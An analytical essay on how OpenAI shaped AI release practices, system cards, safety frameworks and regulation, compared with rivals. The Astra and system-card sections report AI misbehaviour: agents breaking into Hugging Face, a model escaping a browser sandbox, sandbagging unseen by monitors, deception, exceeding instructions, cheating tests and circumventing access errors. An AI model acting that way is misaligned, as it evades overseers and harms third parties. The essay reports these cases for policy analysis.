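In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump and had therefore treated weak systems such as GPT-2 with outsized caution. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, which is what the company now calls iterative deployment. He also thought the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019.

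A year later, Altman came closer to Brundage's account on the first point by tracing iterative deployment back to GPT-2, but he also called the original concern "a misplaced worry".

GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, as Brundage accepts, but OpenAI could still have been right to wait. In early 2019 nobody knew how people would use a machine that wrote plausible news. Waiting also did little harm, since it only delayed outside researchers' work by some months on a model that had no commercial use yet.

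How OpenAI remembers GPT-2 affects how it will handle later releases. If managers judge each precaution by whether a disaster followed, nearly every precaution will look excessive, because most risky releases don't end in disaster. Barkett and colleagues describe organisations that came to see precautions this way and later had disasters. Brundage warned that OpenAI was coming to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and to keep releasing models in the meantime.

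### GPT-3 and structured access

GPT-3 was far too expensive for a student to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and in June it began letting selected developers use the model through an API, a service that takes text from a customer's program and sends back the model's reply. The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. This arrangement, known as structured access, gave OpenAI control it had never had over GPT-2. The company could see how customers used the model, cut off the ones who abused it and change the rules later.

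AI21, which had followed OpenAI's lead on GPT-2, offered its own large model, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, through a similar service. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, did the same with Yuan 1.0. This doesn't show that they shared OpenAI's concerns about safety, because a company that charges for access to a model would have little reason to give it away.

Other groups set out to reverse OpenAI's choice. Between February and July 2022, EleutherAI, Meta and the research collaboration BigScience released the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Meta argued that restricted access had kept researchers from learning how large models work and from reducing their bias. BigScience wanted more than a few companies to have full access. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, hoped to speed up safety research. Its co-founder Leahy had kept a much smaller model private in 2019 for the sake of a norm.

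OpenAI therefore influenced both sides. Its opponents needed about two years to publish a model of GPT-3's size. By then Google and DeepMind had better models, so the published weights probably did little to speed up the leading companies.

Google had not released those models either. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason. Managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands, and Google was reluctant to use them even in its internal products. If she is right, Google, the most capable of OpenAI's rivals, would probably have kept its weights private without OpenAI's example.

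### GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published much of how it trained the model. EleutherAI based its own training settings on those details because it lacked the resources to search for good ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training details as well as the weights. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

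GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. In the system card, its report on the model's risks, test results and safeguards, OpenAI said it took so long partly because it feared a race. It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up other developers. They suggested waiting another six months and publicising the model less, but OpenAI did not wait.

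The long wait was also incomplete, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users soon got it to threaten them. Anthropic also kept its first Claude private over much the same period, and it cannot have been copying OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI had not yet announced it.

### Restricting models that can hack

In 2026 developers became more careful about which users could use their models' most dangerous abilities. Anthropic imposed the strictest limits, in April, but OpenAI had started vetting users two months earlier.

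On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was treating it as though it might. Anybody could use the model for ordinary programming, but OpenAI used filters to block suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot in which security professionals could prove their identity to have fewer requests blocked. Those who needed more access could apply to an invitation-only programme.

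On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also invited other AI developers to help set standards for the industry.

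A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. It planned to extend its vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and to reserve the new model for the highest tiers. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) the company objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a reply to Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the timing but probably not the plan, since OpenAI could hardly have designed and trained the model in a week.

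Only about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could be fairly sure that none of them was criminal, but a small hospital or a volunteer maintaining a software library might have had no access. OpenAI could reach many more of these defenders, but ran a greater risk of approving an attacker. Its model was also weaker, which made wide access easier to justify.

In June Anthropic moved to a design closer to OpenAI's. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

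### Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, while it isolated its test systems and monitored its agents more closely. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until safeguards were ready. Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

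OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken control of the computer it was running on. OpenAI held back one large training run for future versions until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer.

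A company spokesperson told Forlini that the pause and extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). The model came out as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI made the standard version refuse advanced security work, such as writing a program to show that a flaw is exploitable. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use Astra's full cyber abilities.

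OpenAI reported improvements in Astra's safety. When researchers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published at the release, also said that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. When researchers told the model to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with extra monitoring.

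On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October and had expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In 2019 OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do.

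Some people suspected that cancelling Astra 6.1 was a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. These drawbacks make OpenAI's stated reason easier to believe. But OpenAI set the standard and did the testing itself. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

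### Did rivals slow down?

Rivals kept releasing models through September. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced Astra's rating, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Google at first limited access to selected users, which might have been caution or an ordinary product preview. By mid-November Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2. No rival is known to have held back a model because OpenAI did, though one may have run extra tests without saying so.

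On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three access tiers, for which security professionals can apply. This looks much like OpenAI's programme, which had tiers first. But Anthropic had promised a verification programme in April, when it announced Mythos Preview, so the Astra decisions can't have prompted it. OpenAI's pilot in February might have, though Anthropic would have needed a system like this anyway once it wanted more than about 50 customers for its strongest model.

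OpenAI meanwhile moved towards Anthropic's position. In April it had objected to deciding centrally who could have access, but in September it picked a small group of testers for Astra and declined to name them. The most likely explanation is that both companies had built models that could do serious damage, and each found its first approach too strict or too loose for such models.

### Which practice lasted

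OpenAI stopped releasing its main models in order of size after GPT-2. Structured access, in which people can use a model but its developer keeps the weights private, lasted much longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still handled their best models this way in 2026. Vetting depends on it, because nobody can check the users of a model that anyone can download. OpenAI was the first to offer a leading language model through structured access, and at least AI21 and Inspur adopted it too. It never became universal. Several Chinese developers publish weights, and OpenAI released two downloadable models of its own in August 2025. Earlier that year, Altman had said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025).

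Commercial motives explain structured access at least as well as safety does. The API was OpenAI's first major product, and the company could not have charged much for GPT-3 if anybody could have downloaded it. Altman also saw competitive reasons to release a model openly. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) reproduced after it came out in a lawsuit, he wanted to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI, a company known for open models, or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. In the passage, Altman does not mention misuse, the reason OpenAI had given for holding back the far weaker GPT-2.

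OpenAI also has a commercial reason to offer vetted access to cyber abilities. Forlini reports that the company regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The vetting can still be sincere, and a safeguard that pays for itself is more likely to last. But the commercial motive means that other companies had reason to adopt the practice even without OpenAI's example.

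Three decisions are the hardest to explain commercially, because OpenAI gave something up by making them: holding back GPT-2, delaying Astra and cancelling GPT-6.1. Only the GPT-2 decision drew open imitators, and most of them were waiting for OpenAI to publish so that they could too. OpenAI's clearest influence on release practice therefore came in 2019, with a model that cost perhaps $50,000 to copy. That influence depended on having the model a few months before others did, which gives the Charter some support, but it didn't require the much larger spending that OpenAI later justified by the need to stay at the frontier.

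## System cards and safety frameworks compared across companies

Companies seldom admit to copying a rival's release decisions, though some did with GPT-2. Safety documents are often better evidence of copying, because readers can compare their names, headings and definitions. If unusual ones reappear in a rival's document a few months later, imitation is a likely explanation.

Laws can show signs of a company's influence too. If legislators adopt a term that one company made common, they probably knew of that company's practice. Once the law takes effect, though, new similarities between companies are weaker evidence that one copied another.

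The most useful documents to compare are system cards, which usually cover one model each, and safety frameworks, which are policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### From model cards to system cards

In October 2018 Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, nearly all at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with every trained model, a page or two describing the model's intended uses, accuracy for different groups of people and known limits. The final paper appeared in January 2019, and one of its worked examples was a program that detected smiles in photographs. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, credits model cards and a similar proposal for datasets with setting the template for AI documentation. Zhu also cites a survey of 32,111 model cards, which found that developers, most of them far from the frontier, filled them in very unevenly.

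OpenAI adopted the practice of publishing cards about its models from others. It wrote a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019. The name "system card" came from Meta, which used it in February 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts. Two months later OpenAI published a long account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, and said model cards and system cards had inspired it.

OpenAI turned the system card into a long report on what a leading model might do when misused or acting on its own. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was about 60 pages long. It described how outside experts had tried to get the model's help with dangerous chemicals, and how an outside group had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. It also included some of the harmful answers GPT-4 had given before safety training.

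Anthropic called its equivalent documents model cards until February 2025, when it published a "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had by then used the term for nearly three years, so Anthropic very probably took the name from OpenAI. OpenAI's influence on the contents is harder to establish. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to publish reports on major new models. GPT-4's card was the best-known example, but the promise gave each company a reason to write one apart from OpenAI's example.

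In November 2026 Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents system cards as trading cards, covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers publish less about severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies promised to assess the safety of their models before release, but they can do so without making their findings public.

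### What a 2026 card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as the model. The card covers harmful requests, users under 18, attempts to trick the model, medical questions, factual errors, alignment and the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks.

Many of the tests compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to cheat by attacking the test equipment. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In another test, the models ran into a warning or an access error while doing office work. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI wrote this second test after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model to pass it.

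OpenAI also describes how Astra broke out of a web browser while OpenAI's experts supervised it without giving hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, then needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company and one of the outside testers, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That result is more reassuring than OpenAI's own, and both appear in the same document.

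OpenAI also reports mistakes in its testing. It retired one biology test partly because some interim versions of the model had found a clue to the answer in a variable name. Six days after the release, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on health questions.

The card has serious gaps, however. In the data section, OpenAI describes Astra's training data in a single sentence. The alignment results may also make the model look better aligned than it is. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra recognised tests more often, and the newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

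Anthropic was already writing at length about alignment a year earlier. The alignment assessment in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up 65 pages, or 44% of the document. Anthropic's example may have led OpenAI to expand its own alignment tests, or both companies may have been reacting to models that had started to cheat.

In the Astra card OpenAI also describes training the model on examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, a year after Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude. The original constitution was a list of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's first Model Spec concentrated on whose instructions should take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things, and gave worked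 examples. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long essay addressed to Claude, which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and leaves more to the model's judgement. Both companies use these documents in training, and outsiders can check a model's behaviour against them. Anthropic published its document first, so it cannot have got the idea from the Model Spec.

### Late and missing cards

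A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use a model and outside researchers can still warn people about it. Developers have several times released a model without publishing its system card that day.

| Model | Developer | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
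| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Early 2026 | None of its own |

OpenAI had the longest delay in the table, publishing the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) 87 days after it released the model. The card describes safety work done before the release, so OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in time but had not yet told the public the results.

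The companies had explanations for some of these cases. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need a card. Exempting non-frontier models is reasonable for a minor update, but it lets the developer decide which of its models deserve scrutiny.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the stronger Pro version. For the next generation, OpenAI ran its default safety tests on GPT-5.5, the weaker version, and said the results were generally a good guide to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It explained that Pro was the same underlying model with more computation running in parallel. But extra computation can make a model more capable, and GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index in the spring of 2026.

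xAI's lapse broke an explicit promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI had committed to sharing test results in its own framework and then released Grok 4 without a card.

If OpenAI gets some credit for its rivals' system cards, it may also deserve some blame for those cards being late, since it had already delayed the card for GPT-4o, which came out ten months before Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would be hard to prove, because Google and xAI were rushing to release models for their own reasons, and neither is known to have cited OpenAI's delay as an excuse.

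OpenAI did better with Astra, disclosing the model's possible Critical rating in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching that conclusion and nearly four weeks before release.

### Who wrote the first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, using an idea the testing organisation METR had helped develop. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, finds the same core in all three. Each company names capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards, and promises to add those safeguards if a model reaches these capabilities, or to stop if the safeguards seem insufficient.

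Anthropic used this structure before OpenAI did, but OpenAI may not have simply copied it. OpenAI announced a preparedness team in October 2023, when the British government was asking leading developers for their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell how much of the Preparedness Framework was a response to Anthropic and how much to the summit.

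OpenAI's use of separate ratings for each kind of risk is the best candidate for a case where it influenced other companies' frameworks. Anthropic at first gave each model one overall safety level, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and would release it only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. Google's 2024 framework also had separate thresholds for each kind of risk, and Anthropic adopted separate thresholds that October. Both companies may have learned this from OpenAI, but a hacking test reveals little about biological risk, so a careful developer could easily have arrived at the same approach independently.

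Since its April 2025 revision, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. The development requirement is why OpenAI had to restrict its own staff's use of Astra. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders decide.

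### How frameworks spread

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. According to Pistillo, the promise included the core elements of the existing policies. In September 2026, Zhu counted 12 developers that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Activity peaked in 2025, when 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

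Several of the twelve companies with published frameworks have never had one of the world's best models. They published because they had promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would, so the summit probably did more to spread frameworks than any company's example. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that made the promise but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

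In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a Chinese framework as an example for developers to adopt. Zhang and colleagues describe its "yellow lines", which require extra protection and oversight, and its "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release. The framework clearly resembles the American ones, but the resemblance doesn't show which of them the laboratory had in mind.

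Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The frameworks also share weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment to look for unforeseen kinds of risk, and vague conditions for important steps such as pausing development.

### How much the frameworks promise

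Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and colleagues then checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. OpenAI scored best on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic did better on safeguards and on assigning responsibility for them. A company that copied the best answer to every question would have scored 54%.

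These scores fit the worry that later adopters copy the visible part of a safeguard. The two companies that wrote frameworks first still had the most detailed ones two years later, and most of the others had adopted the format with far fewer commitments. But the study measured only what the companies had written, so it would give a high score to a developer that broke detailed promises and a low score to one with careful staff and a vague document.

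Zhu studied whether companies are open about changes to their safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across 43 versions. Someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would miss 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient one that accepts vague mentions. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, and companies were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening.

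OpenAI has revised its framework once. It clearly announced 18 of the 42 material changes, hinted at 14 and left out 10. Under the strict standard, which counts hints as unannounced, it failed to announce 57%, the lowest share for any company. But 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access", but in 2025 it left outside testing to its own discretion. This change is not among the 12 items in its change log.

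Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. When other Claude models classified a sample, the totals shifted by a few points, but these models also classified most changes as weakenings.

### OpenAI's fall in the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the computing power it used in training. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. OpenAI, assessed on its o3 model, lost 14 points and was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, OpenAI dropped from second place in 2023 to second-last.

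Some of the fall reflects a harder test. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, changed most of the others and made several stricter. But every company faced the same new indicators, and Anthropic lost only five points. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except a public reward scheme for reporting faults and a policy on keeping users' data.

The table shows the three studies' results for five large American developers. Zhu's column gives the share of material changes that each company did not clearly announce. For Anthropic, it leaves out five revisions for which the company published marked-up texts showing every edit.

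| Developer | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Changes not clearly announced (Zhu) | Change in transparency score (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 62% | −5 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 57% | −14 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | −29 |
| Google | 20% | 63% | −6 |
| xAI | 16% | No account published | New in 2025 |

IBM, which has no frontier model, was the most transparent company, with 95 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 points each, and Stanford HAI notes that neither shared any information about the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce them.

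OpenAI may also have set an example of secrecy with GPT-4. Two months after that model's release, Google left the size of PaLM 2 out of its report, though it had disclosed the size of the previous version. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google and four other companies a score of zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. But competition gave OpenAI's rivals a strong reason to keep such details secret even without OpenAI's example, just as the White House promise gave them a reason to publish cards.

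### Which company practices became law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Much of what these rules require resembles what companies were already doing.

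| Duty | Where it applies | Earlier company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Anthropic (September 2023), then OpenAI (December 2023) |
| Report on each major new model | SB 53, EU code | Google researchers' model cards, then OpenAI's system cards |
| Explain changes to the framework | SB 53, EU code | Anthropic's change log (October 2024), then OpenAI's (April 2025) |
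| Report serious incidents by a deadline | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | No common practice among AI developers |

OpenAI's influence is clearest in California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law explicitly allows them to publish it in a system card, a term OpenAI had made common, or a model card, a term Google's researchers had coined.

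The duty to write a framework owes more to Anthropic than to OpenAI or Google, whose frameworks were evidence that competing companies could accept one. The deadlines for reporting incidents look similar to those in existing rules on cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for a safety incident. The EU code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

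OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, but the company stopped tracking it in April 2025. Three months later, the EU code listed a matching risk, harmful manipulation, among four that require special attention. Google added manipulation to its framework that September, more likely because of the EU code than because of OpenAI's abandoned category.

If OpenAI had never been at the frontier, the safety frameworks in these laws would probably be much the same, since Anthropic published first. The reports on new models are better evidence of OpenAI's influence. Outsiders paid attention to the GPT-4 card because GPT-4 was the best model in the world, and the public learns most from tests for dangerous capabilities when the model is that strong. But Anthropic published its own safety evaluations with Claude 2 in July 2023, so legislators would have had another example within four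 months.

Companies have since begun to copy the law's wording. Zhu found that part of a framework Anthropic wrote for compliance follows SB 53 almost word for word. The law requires a developer that changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require a list of the changes. In Zhu's data, companies failed to announce 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

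SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This makes written promises more believable, but it gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is hard to break.

The law matters most for developers that ignored the voluntary practice. xAI released Grok 4 six weeks before publishing its card and faced no penalty. Doing the same with a new frontier model in California today would break the law.

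## The public record of OpenAI's access to lawmakers

OpenAI also tries to shape laws directly by testifying, lobbying and publishing proposals. It has little trouble getting meetings with policymakers. In the first week of June 2026, Altman visited the White House and was also due to see the Republican Speaker of the House, the Democratic leader in the Senate and Senator Bernie Sanders, who has been outspoken about AI's effect on jobs (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Such meetings show that OpenAI has access to policymakers, but not that it influences their decisions.

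Where OpenAI did help to change a law, it also matters whether the change strengthened safety rules or weakened or delayed them.

### Comparing requests with results

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), by the political scientist Andreas Dür, describes three ways researchers can separate influence from access. They can trace a decision through documents and interviews, ask insiders which groups had influence, or compare what a group asked for with what lawmakers enacted. The last method, known as preference attainment, suits OpenAI because the company has put many of its requests in writing.

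Suppose a bill starts at 8 on a scale where 0 means no duties for AI developers and 10 means every model needs a licence. A company asks for a 4 and the legislature passes a 5. The bill moved three points in the company's direction, but the company may have contributed nothing to that change if every other large employer also wanted a 4, or if the governor had threatened to veto anything above 5. The method therefore works best when a company wants something its usual allies don't.

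Blocking a law is easier than passing one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that most of the time nothing changed and the richer side had surprisingly little advantage. So the failure of a bill OpenAI opposed is weaker evidence of its influence than the passage of one it wanted.

### The 2023 licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, two months after releasing GPT-4, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He wanted a federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences and enforce safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators, including one Republican, who supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

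Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies and had no frontier model, made much the same request to the subcommittee. He wanted an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. The Associated Press (2023) reported that IBM's witness instead asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI. Altman's request was more surprising than Marcus's because he was asking the government to license his own company's main product.

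Seven weeks later, *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a longer case for safety standards, registration of frontier development and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote it with staff from Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks. The paper said that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement.

The licensing proposal brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but Congress created no licensing agency. The closest federal measure was an executive order of October 2023, in which President Biden required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May, Altman told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this change of tone with his earlier testimony.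 *The Washington Post* reported that he also called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". Within two years of the licensing proposal, he was arguing against something very close to it.

### Invitations, commitments and testing

A White House meeting in 2023 is clearer evidence that frontier status brings access. On 4 May, Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. An official said Meta was not there because the meeting was for companies then leading the field.

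Meta did join in July, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised to publish reports on new models, which they now do through system cards. Amazon was one of the seven, although it had no leading model. All seven accepted the same text, so the commitments don't show which company, if any, persuaded the government of anything.

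In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

Being at the frontier matters more for testing than for testimony, because government scientists learn most about coming dangers from the strongest models. Only a few companies can provide a model that demonstrates the risks of AI, whereas anyone can tell a senator about them. The agreements improved safety by giving both governments knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. The part of that gain that depended on OpenAI was smaller, since Anthropic signed with the American institute on the same day.

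### Lobbyists and campaign money

OpenAI spends little on lobbying by the standards of large technology companies. It spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's spending rose to $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Anthropic $1.97 million, according to Quartz (2026).

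A company evidently doesn't need the best model to spend heavily on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. Even ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, spent more than OpenAI in the first quarter, according to figures from the campaign group Tech Oversight.

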